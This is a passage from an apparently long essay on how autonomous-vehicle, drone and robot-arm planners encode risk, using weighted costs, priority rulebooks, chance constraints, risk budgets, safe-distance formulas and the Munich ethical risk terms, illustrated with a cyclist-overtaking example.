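Apollo's weights multiply terms with different scales, so they don't show that travel counts twice as much as safety. The post describes collision costs in such planners as rising when the trajectory gets closer to an obstacle, and its sample code adds up one divided by the distance at each point. Under that formula, moving one point of the trajectory from 2 metres to 1 metre away from a cyclist raises the collision cost by 0.5. With Apollo's default weights, a fall of 0.25 in the travel cost would offset that increase. A lorry at the same distance would add the same amount as the cyclist,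 because the formula includes neither the probability of a collision nor the harm. The default weights therefore set an exchange rate between a travel score and a closeness score, but not between seconds and injuries.

Apollo's 6.0.0 release also has an optimiser that plans only the path and leaves speed to other modules. Its documentation, reproduced in *分段加加速度路径优化* ("Piecewise jerk path optimisation"), shows that it treats safety mainly as a hard constraint. The path must stay between left and right bounds that the software draws around obstacles. Within the bounds, the cost function penalises distance from the reference line, lack of smoothness, and distance from the midpoint between the bounds.

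On a straight stretch where the car holds a constant offset l from the reference line, the smoothness terms vanish. If m is the offset of the midpoint, the optimiser minimises

w_l l² + w_obs (l − m)²

and the best offset is l = m × w_obs / (w_l + w_obs). Suppose a cyclist on the right pushes the midpoint one metre to the left. With equal weights, the car moves over by half a metre. If w_obs is four times w_l, it moves over by 80 centimetres. This ratio therefore determines how much room the cyclist gets beyond the required minimum. But it can't be converted into seconds, because delay doesn't appear in the formula, and it takes no account of who or what is on each side.

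Autoware, another open-source driving system, has a module that adjusts the car's speed along a chosen path. According to Autoware's *Velocity Smoother*, one version, JerkFiltered, rewards the square of the speed and penalises the square of any excess over limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. Documentation for Autoware 2.0.0 gives JerkFiltered as the default. Considering only speed, v, and its limit, L, it minimises −v² + k(v − L)², where k is the weight on breaking the limit. For k above 1, the minimum is at v = L × k / (k − 1). If the limit is 50 km/h, the car exceeds it by 0.5 km/h when k is 101 and by 5 km/h when k is 11. So even a speed limit is traded against going faster when it enters the formula as a penalty. But this formula has no collision term, so none of its weights could set how much danger to a cyclist the planner accepts for more speed.

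That trade-off also depends on other settings. In Autoware 2.0.0, lane_change.param.yaml has a collision-check option called use_all_predicted_paths. Judging by its name, it determines whether the car checks a lane change against every path the software predicts for another vehicle or only some. Turning off such an option would let the car accept more gaps without any change to the weights.

The Munich code has an explicit risk term. Geisslinger and colleagues provide three weight files, weights_ethical.json, weights_ego.json and weights_standard.json, in a repository they last updated in July 2023, and users can select one with a short command. The "ethical" planner counts everyone's risk, including the cyclist's. The "ego" planner counts only the risk to the car, and the "standard" planner ignores risk in its scoring.

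In their published test, Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles in the risk term equal weights, but only as an example. They left the real values to a future social consensus. Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. One principle uses average risk, which might be around 0.000005, while another uses the worst possible harm regardless of probability, which might be 0.5. Without further adjustment, the second number is 100,000 times larger. The planner includes an exponent that can shrink it, so the exponent matters as much as the weights. Equal weights within the risk term also don't determine how much risk counts against time.

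### Duties as constraints, goals as costs

Apollo's path optimiser treats staying clear of obstacles as a constraint and smoothness as a cost. Sarah Thornton, Christian Gerdes and colleagues at Stanford University connected this distinction to moral philosophy. In work listed on the university's *Ethical Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* page, they asked which parts of driving should be constraints and which should be costs. A constraint resembles a duty in deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. A cost resembles consequentialist reasoning, which compares the good and bad results of each option.

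In the cyclist case, the planner could treat the double yellow line as a hard constraint, or it could add a penalty for crossing the line that the car accepts once the delay is long enough. Avoiding a collision with the cyclist seems a better candidate for a hard constraint, but a car can't always satisfy every constraint. Engineers can handle this by letting the car break a constraint at a very large penalty. The controller then always finds some trajectory, and the sizes of the penalties determine which constraint the car breaks first.

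So the planner still needs weights when duties conflict. Small changes in those weights can have large effects. Maurer and Gerdes observe in *Autonomes Fahren* that slightly different definitions of a vehicle's goals can produce behaviour that reflects very different virtues.

Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, took another approach to controlling a car's speed as it nears a pedestrian who may or may not cross. Thornton used two rounds of value sensitive design, a method that starts from the values of the people a technology affects. The model assigns a probability to the pedestrian crossing and calculates the best acceleration for each probability. Thornton tested the resulting speed control on a real car on a closed course. A car that slows whenever there is some chance of a crossing will often slow unnecessarily, so how cautiously it drives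 still depends on how the model weighs a delay against a collision.

### Ranking goals instead of weighing them

A priority order avoids having to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. In the strict form, called lexicographic optimisation, the planner compares two trajectories on the most important goal and moves on to the next only if they are exactly tied. In the usual method, as Halder and colleagues describe it, the planner finds the best achievable value for the top goal, holds it fixed, finds the best value for the next goal, and so on down the list. Each step adds a constraint, so long lists take a lot of computation.

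Researchers have ranked both people and rules in this way. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a planner by Wang and colleagues (2020) that ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in that order. It also says that planners of this general type often need careful tuning, so somebody still has to choose some numbers even with a ranking.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a more flexible ranking at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a trajectory breaks some requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might multiply the time spent above the limit by the size of the excess, and a rule about collisions with people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Because the rules measure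 the degree of violation, the car can still choose a trajectory when it can't comply. No outcome counts as infeasible, and the car takes the least terrible option even when every option is terrible.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. As *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains, one rule can rank above another, or the two can be equivalent or incomparable, meaning that the rulebook leaves their order open. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more severely than y does, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more severely. When the rules are ranked in a single list with no ties, choosing the best trajectory is lexicographic optimisation.

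Censi and colleagues showed that the order of the rules changes how a car overtakes a stationary vehicle. If staying in the lane ranked above keeping clear of the vehicle, the planner kept the car within the lane and passed close to the vehicle. If clearance ranked higher, the car crossed the lane boundary and left more room. In another experiment, they gave the planner of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. They limited braking to 3.5 m/s², so the car needed about 12.9 metres to stop and couldn't avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner steered into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to slow down. When avoiding an at-fault collision ranked higher, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it would hit a vehicle driving the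 wrong way at a higher speed, because under that order no reduction in impact speed could outweigh being at fault.

The company's production software had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open for discussion. Rulebooks limit the number of goals traded off through weights but don't eliminate weights, because rules of equal rank can still be combined in a weighted sum. In a third experiment, the planner weighed changing lanes too close to a junction against turning too sharply, and the choice of weighting constant changed the car's path.

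### Where ranking and weighing disagree

In the cyclist example, a planner that uses a weighted sum with a risk weight of 100,000 passes to save 8 seconds. That weight makes the 0.000005 risk of passing equivalent to half a second of delay, so the planner passes whenever staying behind would take longer than that. A planner that strictly ranks risk above time stays behind even if the delay is 8 hours, because the risk of staying behind is zero.

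Weights can also fail to protect a goal that everyone agrees should come first. Halder and colleagues consider a car approaching a broken-down vehicle. They rank avoiding a collision above making progress, and progress above staying in the lane, and give each violation a whole-number severity. The last two columns below show the weighted totals of these severities under two sets of weights.

| Trajectory | Collision | Lost progress | Lane violation | Equal weights | Weights of 28, 4 and 1 |
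|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the line and returns | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Crosses the line, doesn't return in time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Similar, with a worse lane violation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Stays in lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Stays in lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 44 |

The same trajectory is best under both the ranking and equal weights. If oncoming traffic rules out the three trajectories that cross the line, the ranking places staying in the lane without colliding above colliding, but with equal weights the two options tie, because colliding brings slightly better progress.

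The weights of 28, 4 and 1 reproduce the ranking exactly. In this example the lane violation can't exceed 3 and lost progress can't exceed 6, so one step of lost progress outweighs the worst lane violation, and one collision outweighs the worst lane violation and the most lost progress combined. Halder and colleagues combine the severities into one number in a similar way, which lets an ordinary optimiser follow the ranking.

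This works only because severity comes in whole steps. Risk can take any value, so for any fixed weight, some differences in risk are too small to outweigh 8 seconds. At a risk weight of 2.6 billion, for example, the car passes if the risk is below about 3 in a billion. Razzaq and colleagues prove that no formula can turn a strict ranking of continuous costs into a single score. Distinguishing levels of the top goal would use up all the score's values, leaving none for the other goals. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) approximates a ranking by repeatedly adjusting the weights during the calculation, so that lower goals lose influence faster than higher ones. In a simulated driving task, this method did better than solving for one goal at a time.

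### When a tiny difference overrides everything else

A strict ranking can let a trivial gain in safety override every other goal. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories, one with costs of 3.005 and 100 and the other with costs of 3.006 and 2. Under a strict ranking, the planner picks the first because its top-ranked cost is 0.001 lower, even though its second cost is 98 higher. Razzaq and colleagues add that exact ties almost never happen with continuous costs, so the lower goals have practically no influence. A parked car that ranked continuously measured risk above progress would have no reason to start driving.

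One reply is to treat small differences as ties. Razzaq and colleagues let the planner keep every trajectory that comes within a set tolerance of the best on the top-priority goal, and then choose among these by the next goal. If the tolerance for risk is 0.00001, passing the cyclist and staying behind count as equally safe, so the car passes. It would pass even to save one second, because the planner ignores differences in risk within the tolerance. Setting the tolerance is therefore a value choice, and the tolerance applies again each time the planner chooses a new trajectory.

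With two goals, a ranking with tolerances gives a result close to that of the strict ranking, but with three or more the results can be very different. Suppose a planner ranks risk, then delay, then discomfort, with tolerances of 1 in a million for risk and 1 second for delay. Staying behind has no risk, a delay of 8 seconds and a discomfort of 1. A violent swerve has a risk of 0.9 in a million, no delay and a discomfort of 50. The strict ranking chooses to stay behind. With tolerances, the planner treats both options as equally safe, rejects staying behind because of the delay, and chooses the swerve no matter how high its discomfort is. Razzaq and colleagues avoid this by finding the full range of best trade-offs before applying the ranking.

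Halder and colleagues instead divide each cost into steps of severity. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h could fall into the same step, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would fall into a worse one. Two nearly equal costs then usually count as tied, but they can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary between steps, in which case the tiny difference again determines the choice. Coarse steps can also hide large differences. In the broken-down-vehicle example, collisions have only one step, so a gentle bump counts the same as a crash at full speed.

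A partial order can leave two goals unranked when there is no good reason to rank them. One of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks leaves clearance and lane keeping unranked, so the car may either squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or cross the line to leave more room. The car can only do one of these, and Halder and colleagues note that rulebooks can leave several such options with no way to choose between them. In nuTonomy's process, developers settled the remaining priorities until they had a complete order. Censi and colleagues wanted public debate and regulation to fix the priorities that concern safety and liability, so that engineers would decide only the rest.

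Rules that a car can satisfy completely also produce ties. In the overtaking experiment, the clearance rule's violation score was max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the sideways distance to the stationary vehicle and C₀ is the required distance. Every trajectory that leaves at least C₀ scores zero, so lower-priority goals can decide between them. If a similar rule required 1.5 metres for a cyclist, passing at 1.5 metres would tie with staying behind, and the car would pass to save time. If there were room for only 1.49 metres, it would wait, however long the delay. Censi and colleagues suggest learning C₀ from data so that the car fits in with the local driving culture, but a distance learned that way, like weights fitted to recorded driving, could copy drivers' bad habits.

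## Risk thresholds in cars, drones and robot arms

When a planner gives risk a weight, it accepts more risk only if the time saved is worth it. If its only rule about risk is a threshold, it ignores risk below the threshold and rejects anything above it, whatever the benefit. With a threshold of 4 in a million, the car may pass the cyclist at a risk of 3.9 in a million to save a tenth of a second, but at 4.1 in a million it has to wait even if the passenger loses an hour.

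Even a very large penalty for collisions can't guarantee that the probability of failure stays within a bound, because a large enough benefit still outweighs the penalty, as Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*.

Thresholds also fit the usual engineering definition of safety, which *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) gives as freedom from intolerable risk. The public may expect something closer to no risk. The review argues that very cautious driving sacrifices mobility, so developers have to find a balance. A threshold expresses that balance as a number, and the ways of choosing it vary. In an example from Ono and colleagues, the passenger of a small automated aircraft sets the limits, accepting a 1% chance of missing a planned stage of the trip but only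 a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which describes a system for checking a car's planned trajectories, uses an "experimentally determined" threshold. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) uses limits of 3, 4 and 6 on its own scale to set driving style, with higher values making the car more aggressive. Passengers or engineers choose the number in all three examples, although people outside the vehicle share the danger.

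### Dividing one allowance among people and moments

Many planners use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a collision anywhere in the plan:

P(collision) ≤ δ

A chance constraint takes no account of harm, so a bump at walking pace counts the same as a fatal crash.

The exact probability is hard to compute because it depends on every road user at every moment. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) describes the standard shortcut, Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. A planner can therefore divide δ into shares and check each event's probability against its own share. If δ is 0.01 and the plan covers 5 road users over 20 time steps, an equal split gives 100 shares of 0.0001 each.

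Each share corresponds to a distance. If the error in predicting the cyclist's sideways position follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the planner has to leave a margin of

σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − γ)

where γ is the share and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5 metres, a share of 0.0001 requires 1.86 metres.

Equal shares leave much of the allowance unused, because a distant car needs none of its 20 shares. Barbosa and Löfberg explain that fixing the shares in advance often makes a plan too cautious, and that the planner can optimise them instead. Suppose only the cyclist is in danger, and only during 4 of the 20 steps. The planner could then assign 0.0025 to each of those steps, which reduces the margin to 1.40 metres. The limit for the whole plan is still 0.01, but the cyclist has 46 centimetres less room. An optimiser uses the allowance where it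 most helps the car, usually near whoever is in the way.

Boole's inequality can also make a limit much stricter than it looks. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) describes this caution as appropriate around pedestrians but finds that it hinders overtaking in races. Most of the extra caution comes from the repeated counting described earlier. If one swerve by the cyclist would cause a collision at all 20 steps, the true probability is about 0.0001, but the sum is 0.002. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) multiplies the chances of avoiding each obstacle instead of adding the collision probabilities. This makes little difference when the collision probabilities are small and independent. For 100 probabilities of 0.0001, it gives a total collision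 risk of 0.00995 instead of 0.01.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023), Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues recover some of the lost efficiency by running several planners at once with different limits. They then estimate the risk of each plan and choose the least cautious one that stays below the real threshold. The robot moves more efficiently, but the people around it lose the extra safety margin that the approximation had accidentally provided.

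### From one plan to an hour of driving

A limit on the risk of each plan only loosely limits the risk of a whole trip. A car that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour. If each plan has a collision probability of up to one in a million, adding the probabilities guarantees only that the hourly risk is at most 0.036, or about one collision every 28 hours.

The real figure may be far lower, because the car carries out only the first step of each plan. If the risk were spread evenly over 20 steps, the hourly total would be 0.0018. But Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, prove that a planner can use its full risk allowance in the first step of every plan, so the total risk can exceed the intended limit by a factor equal to the number of steps in the plan. A car driving beside a cyclist, for example, could keep making plans with a risky first step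 and safe later steps, and replace each plan before it reaches the safe steps. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) also warns that limits on single steps control the risk of a whole drive only very indirectly.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is a risk budget. The planner starts with a fixed allowance, adds a small amount at each step and subtracts the risk of whatever it does. It must always keep enough in reserve for an emergency stop, and it makes that stop if no plan fits the budget. They tested the method in two driving simulations and demonstrated it on an automated heavy truck. They count a stationary vehicle as safe, so the risk of a truck being hit from behind after it stops in its lane doesn't count against the budget.

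For a whole fleet, the limit has to be much lower. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* gives the example of a driver-assistance system used for more than 1,000 hours in each of more than 100,000 vehicles, or more than 100 million hours in total. The approach it describes aims to make a critical event so improbable that nobody expects one during the product's lifetime. Keeping the expected number of collisions below one would require an hourly risk below one in 100 million. By the same calculation as before, each plan could then carry a risk of only about 3 in 10 trillion. With the cyclist's 0.5-metre standard deviation, the margin would grow from 2.4 metres at one in a million to 3.6 metres. Probabilities this small depend on the far edge of the bell curve, where engineers have almost no data to check its shape.

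### Limits on the worst outcomes

A limit on collision probability ignores severity, and a planner can meet a limit on average harm even when a rare outcome would be disastrous. Conditional value at risk addresses both problems by averaging harm over only the worst outcomes. The designer picks a share, such as the worst 0.5%, and limits the average harm within it. A related measure, value at risk, is the greatest harm among the remaining 99.5%, so it doesn't measure how bad the worst 0.5% are.

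Suppose the car can pass the cyclist in two ways. A fast pass has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5. A slow pass through a narrower gap has a 1 in 100 chance of a collision with a harm of 0.05.

| Measure | Fast pass | Slow, narrow pass |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average harm | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Value at risk, 99.5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
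| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The two passes have the same average. A chance constraint of 0.005 permits only the fast pass, while a limit of 0.07 on the average of the worst 0.5% of outcomes permits only the slow one. The passes are equal again when the average covers the worst 5%, because it then includes many harmless outcomes along with the collisions. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the rulebooks described earlier to uncertain outcomes and finds the same kind of reversal. In its example, no trajectory is best under every measure, and the ranking also depends on how much risk counts as acceptable.

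### The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk

Geisslinger and colleagues call the Munich planner's risk threshold the maximum acceptable risk. The planner sorts candidate trajectories into four validity levels and must choose from the highest level that contains any. A trajectory whose risk exceeds the threshold falls to a lower level. When there is no valid trajectory, the planner scores trajectories on risk alone, as described earlier, until a valid one appears again.

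When the planner checks the limit, it combines the car's own risks from several possible collisions:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…(1 − Rₙ)

It doesn't add up risks this way for anyone else, because the car can't detect all the dangers that other people face. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10 million, and each of five nearby vehicles adds a risk of 0.3 in 10 million for the car's passengers and the same for that vehicle's own occupants. The passengers' combined risk is 1.5 in 10 million, which breaks the limit, while the recorded risk for the occupants of each other vehicle is only 0.3 in 10 million. In heavy traffic, danger to the passengers can therefore break the limit before equal danger to others does.

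Geisslinger demonstrates the effect of a risk limit on a rural road with a slow scooter ahead and heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtakes when there is no limit, but stays behind the scooter when the limit is 1 in 10 million, a value he chose as an example. The result depends on how far ahead the car plans. When it planned one second ahead instead of two, it couldn't properly assess the danger of overtaking.

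He then ran 2,000 simulated scenarios with different limits, first with a planner that had no other rule about risk and then with one that also had risk terms in its cost function. The table gives the average risk in units of 1 in 100,000.

| Maximum acceptable risk | Limit alone | Limit plus risk terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
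| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8.6 | 2.5 |

With the limit alone, average risk rose again once the limit became stricter than 1 in 10,000. This is probably because a strict limit more often rules out every candidate trajectory, and a planner with no risk term then chooses among them without considering how dangerous each one is. Total harm from the simulated collisions fell from 15.2 without a limit to 12.0 at 1 in 100,000, but rose to 12.7 at the strictest setting. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths and don't react, so slowing down can cause a collision.

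The team's follow-up, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), bases the limit on risk-benefit analysis, which is already established for approving medicines. It compares automated cars with other kinds of transport and considers how ethical and psychological factors affect whether people accept them. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2018) also looked at the risks people accept in other fields, but their results concern accident rates per distance travelled, whereas a planner needs a limit for each trajectory. Converting one into the other requires an estimate of how often the car will come close to its limit in each kilometre.

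### Safe distances and the assumptions behind them

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety replaces the probability limit with required distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car that follows another road user must keep at least this distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

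Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f is the speed of the road user in front. The formula assumes that the road user in front suddenly brakes at B. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, may still be accelerating at a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. If these assumptions hold, the car behind can always stop in time.

Suppose the car and the cyclist both travel at 5 m/s. If the car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the cyclist brakes at 6 m/s² at most, the car has to stay 10.0 metres behind. Halving the response time cuts the distance to 5.2 metres. Keeping the 1-second response but assuming the car brakes at 8 m/s² cuts it to 7.0 metres, but the passenger then has a more violent stop and any driver behind has less warning.

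These assumptions act as a risk threshold. A cyclist who falls and stops almost at once has exceeded the assumed braking rate, and covering that case would take 12.1 metres. Leaving it out means accepting the risk, but the formula doesn't quantify that risk. Mobileye's researchers wanted regulation to set the assumed values. They guarantee only that the car won't cause a collision, so someone could still get hurt if other people don't behave as the formula assumes.

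### Drones and people on the ground

A drone that fails in flight can kill somebody who has nothing to do with the trip. Route planners can therefore limit expected casualties, the average number of people on the ground that a flight would hurt or kill. Counting deaths only, a simple estimate per flight hour is

E = λ × D × A × P

where λ is the number of failures per hour, D is the number of people per square metre, A is the area the falling drone would hit and P is the chance that a person it hits dies.

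If a drone fails once in 10,000 hours, hits an area of 5 square metres and kills half the people it strikes, it would cause an estimated 0.5 deaths per million flight hours over a suburb with 2,000 people outdoors per square kilometre. Over a festival with 50,000 people per square kilometre, the estimate is 12.5.

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, an international group of aviation authorities, has a method for assessing drone operations that aims for no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours, a target set by comparison with crewed aviation. In the example, this target allows flights over the suburb and rules out hovering over the festival. But if the planner averages the risk over the whole flight, a one-hour trip with two minutes above the festival meets the target, at 0.9 deaths per million hours. A limit at every point along the route would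 forbid the crossing.

Expected casualties are also the same whether a thousand people each face a one-in-a-billion risk of death or one person faces a one-in-a-million risk. A delivery company could therefore stay within its limit by sending every flight over the same few houses.

### Force limits for robot arms

Some factory robots work without a fence and may touch the people beside them. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization published a technical specification for these robots, ISO/TS 15066, which limits the force and pressure of a contact regardless of how unlikely the contact is. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of contact and ignores the harm it would do.

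For the chest, the specification allows a force of 140 newtons if the robot traps a person and twice that in a brief impact. It converts the force into a maximum speed by treating the body as a spring:

v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ = m_H m_R / (m_H + m_R) combines the moving masses of the person (m_H) and the robot (m_R). The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. If the arm's moving mass is 20 kg, μ is 13.3 kg and the arm may approach the chest at up to 0.48 m/s. Since the permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force, halving the force limit would halve the permitted speed and slow the work.

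The force limits come from a review of earlier research and are meant to prevent even minor injuries such as bruises, which the Munich harm score leaves out. The pressure limits come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The specification sets each limit at the 75th percentile of the measurements, so about three-quarters of the participants felt pain at or below the permitted pressure. According to the specification, these values rest on a single study and may change. In 2025 the organization moved its requirements for such workplaces into a revised standard, ISO 10218-2.

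### Robots that freeze

In a dense crowd, every path may bring a robot close enough to someone to exceed a strict risk limit. The robot then stands still or makes pointless detours, which is known as the freezing robot problem. Trautman and Krause, in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), traced the problem to predicting people's movements as if they would ignore the robot. In a real crowd people make room for one another, so a planner that accounts for this can find a way through without loosening the limit.

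To see how errors in the risk estimate contribute, Serfling and colleagues simulated a small robot crossing a corridor full of pedestrians. They kept its collision limit fixed and changed only how much uncertainty the software reported about the pedestrians' movements and the robot's own position. The results below are for the densest crowd. A collision means that the robot and a pedestrian came closer than their combined radius of 0.8 metres.

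| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Average speed | Runs completed | Average estimated risk per step | Steps in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated | Understated | 0.80 m/s | 88% | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Overstated | Understated | 0.72 m/s | 95% | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Overstated | Overstated | 0.80 m/s | 67% | 0.76% | 4.8% |

Overstating the uncertainty about pedestrians made the robot slower but more reliable. Overstating both uncertainties led to the probability dilution described earlier, and the robot sped up and failed in a third of its runs. In all three cases the estimate was far too low, by a factor of more than 50 when the software understated both. The same numerical limit can therefore make one robot stop moving and let another move dangerously, depending on the software that supplies the probabilities.

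### What a limit permits

Critics can object that a risk threshold permits any risk below it. Ono and colleagues note that the best plan for a given goal is typically at the limit of its constraints. A planner that minimises delay within a risk limit will therefore tend to take as much risk as the limit allows, and will routinely expose people nearby to that risk.

One response is to penalize risk below the limit as well. Geisslinger's simulations support this. The best limit without a risk penalty reduced average risk to 7.1 in 100,000, a penalty without a limit reduced it to 3.8, and the two together reduced it to 2.5. But with a penalty, the planner again needs a rule for how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

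A limit can also ignore who bears the risk, particularly when the same person is exposed to it repeatedly. If automated cars pass a cyclist 20 times a day on 250 days a year, and each pass is within the limit at a risk of 1 in 10 million, the cyclist's yearly risk is 1 in 2,000. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes a similar point with a thought experiment about a country where all cars drive themselves. Road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the remaining deaths are of one kind. The article argues that the public would have good reason to reject this outcome despite the much lower total.

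Defenders of limits can answer that weighing costs and benefits protects individuals even less. Tingvall and Lie, in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*, explain that a predefined risk level makes safety a boundary condition of the road system rather than one item in a cost-benefit calculation. With a weighted sum, saving enough minutes for enough passengers can justify any risk to one cyclist. A limit on each person's risk prevents this, as long as it covers repeated exposure and not just a single pass.

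Junietz and colleagues conclude that acceptable risk varies with the group concerned, so a planner could set different limits for different people. It could allow the cyclist only a tenth of the risk it allows the passenger, because only the passenger gains the 8 seconds. The Munich limit is the same for everyone, and in Geisslinger's simulations changing it barely altered how harm was divided among the car's occupants, other road users and vulnerable road users.

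## Rules for sharing risk among road users

A planner can keep everyone's risk below the same limit and still divide the remaining risk very unevenly. A car between a cyclist and a truck, for example, may have several possible positions that meet the limit but divide the risk differently. To choose among them, the planner needs a rule for combining different people's risks.

The Munich planner of Geisslinger and colleagues has such a rule in the risk part of its cost function:

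J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles because they think no single one gives acceptable answers in every situation. Their planner combines terms for total risk (J_B), inequality (J_E), the worst possible harm (J_M) and responsibility (J_R), then adds the result to its costs for comfort and progress.

### What each term measures

The total-risk term is the average risk of all n road users, including the people in the car:

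J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

It follows utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best overall result. A planner that used only this term would put the cyclist in more danger whenever that reduced other people's danger by a larger amount. The average doesn't depend on who bears the risk, so the Munich team added a term for the gaps between people:

J_E = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

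This equality term is meant to stop the planner from putting an exceptionally high risk on one person to keep the total risk low. A collision usually harms a cyclist more than the people in a car, so evening out the risks tends to shift risk from the cyclist to the people in the car.

The car can't compare these risks quite fairly because it can't detect all the dangers that other people face. If the planner added up the passengers' risks and compared the total with the cyclist's one known risk, the passengers would look worse off than they are, and the equality term would shift danger onto the cyclist. Geisslinger therefore enters the risks from each possible collision separately. With a cyclist and a truck nearby, the planner compares four risks: the passengers' risk from hitting the cyclist, the cyclist's risk from the same collision, and the corresponding two for a collision with the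 truck.

The worst-off term ignores probability and looks only at the greatest harm that anyone could suffer:

J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ

Geisslinger and colleagues trace the maximin principle to the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities in a just society must benefit its worst-off members. They wanted the planner to consider harm separately from probability, because a likely bump and an unlikely fatal crash can have the same risk. The planner raises harm to the power γ, which is 1 or more. This brings harm closer in size to the risk terms, but it shrinks small harms far more than large ones. If γ were 10, a harm of 0.9 would become 0.35 and a harm of 0.5 would become 0.001, so the larger harm would count about 360 times as much.

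The worst-off term, J_M, also matters more on a busy street. If one person has a risk of R and everyone else has none, J_B is R/n and J_E is 2R/n, so both shrink as the car detects more people, while J_M stays the same.

The planner subtracts the responsibility term, which reduces the weight on the risk of people who are responsible for the danger:

J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

Each r is between 0, for someone with no responsibility, and just under 1.

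### Where each term fails on its own

Geisslinger gives a case against using any of the first three terms alone. Each case involves two people and two options.

| Only term used | Option the planner picks | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | One person has a 50% chance of a harm of 1.0, the other no risk | Both have a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 |
| Equality | Both are certain to suffer a harm of 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1, the other no risk |
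| Worst-off | They are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of a harm of 1.0 |

An earlier example from Geisslinger and colleagues is more extreme. One option gives a single person a 1% chance of a harm of 1 and leaves a group unharmed. The other is certain to inflict a harm of 0.99 on everybody. The second option scores better on the worst-off term, however large the group is.

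If the terms are combined with equal weights, the planner rejects the choices in the first two rows of the table but still makes the choice in the third. With each weight and γ set to 1, it chooses the certain injuries, which total 0.55 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.25, over the 50% chances of the greatest harm, which total 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. Raising γ makes the difference larger, because it shrinks the 0.6 and leaves the 1 unchanged.

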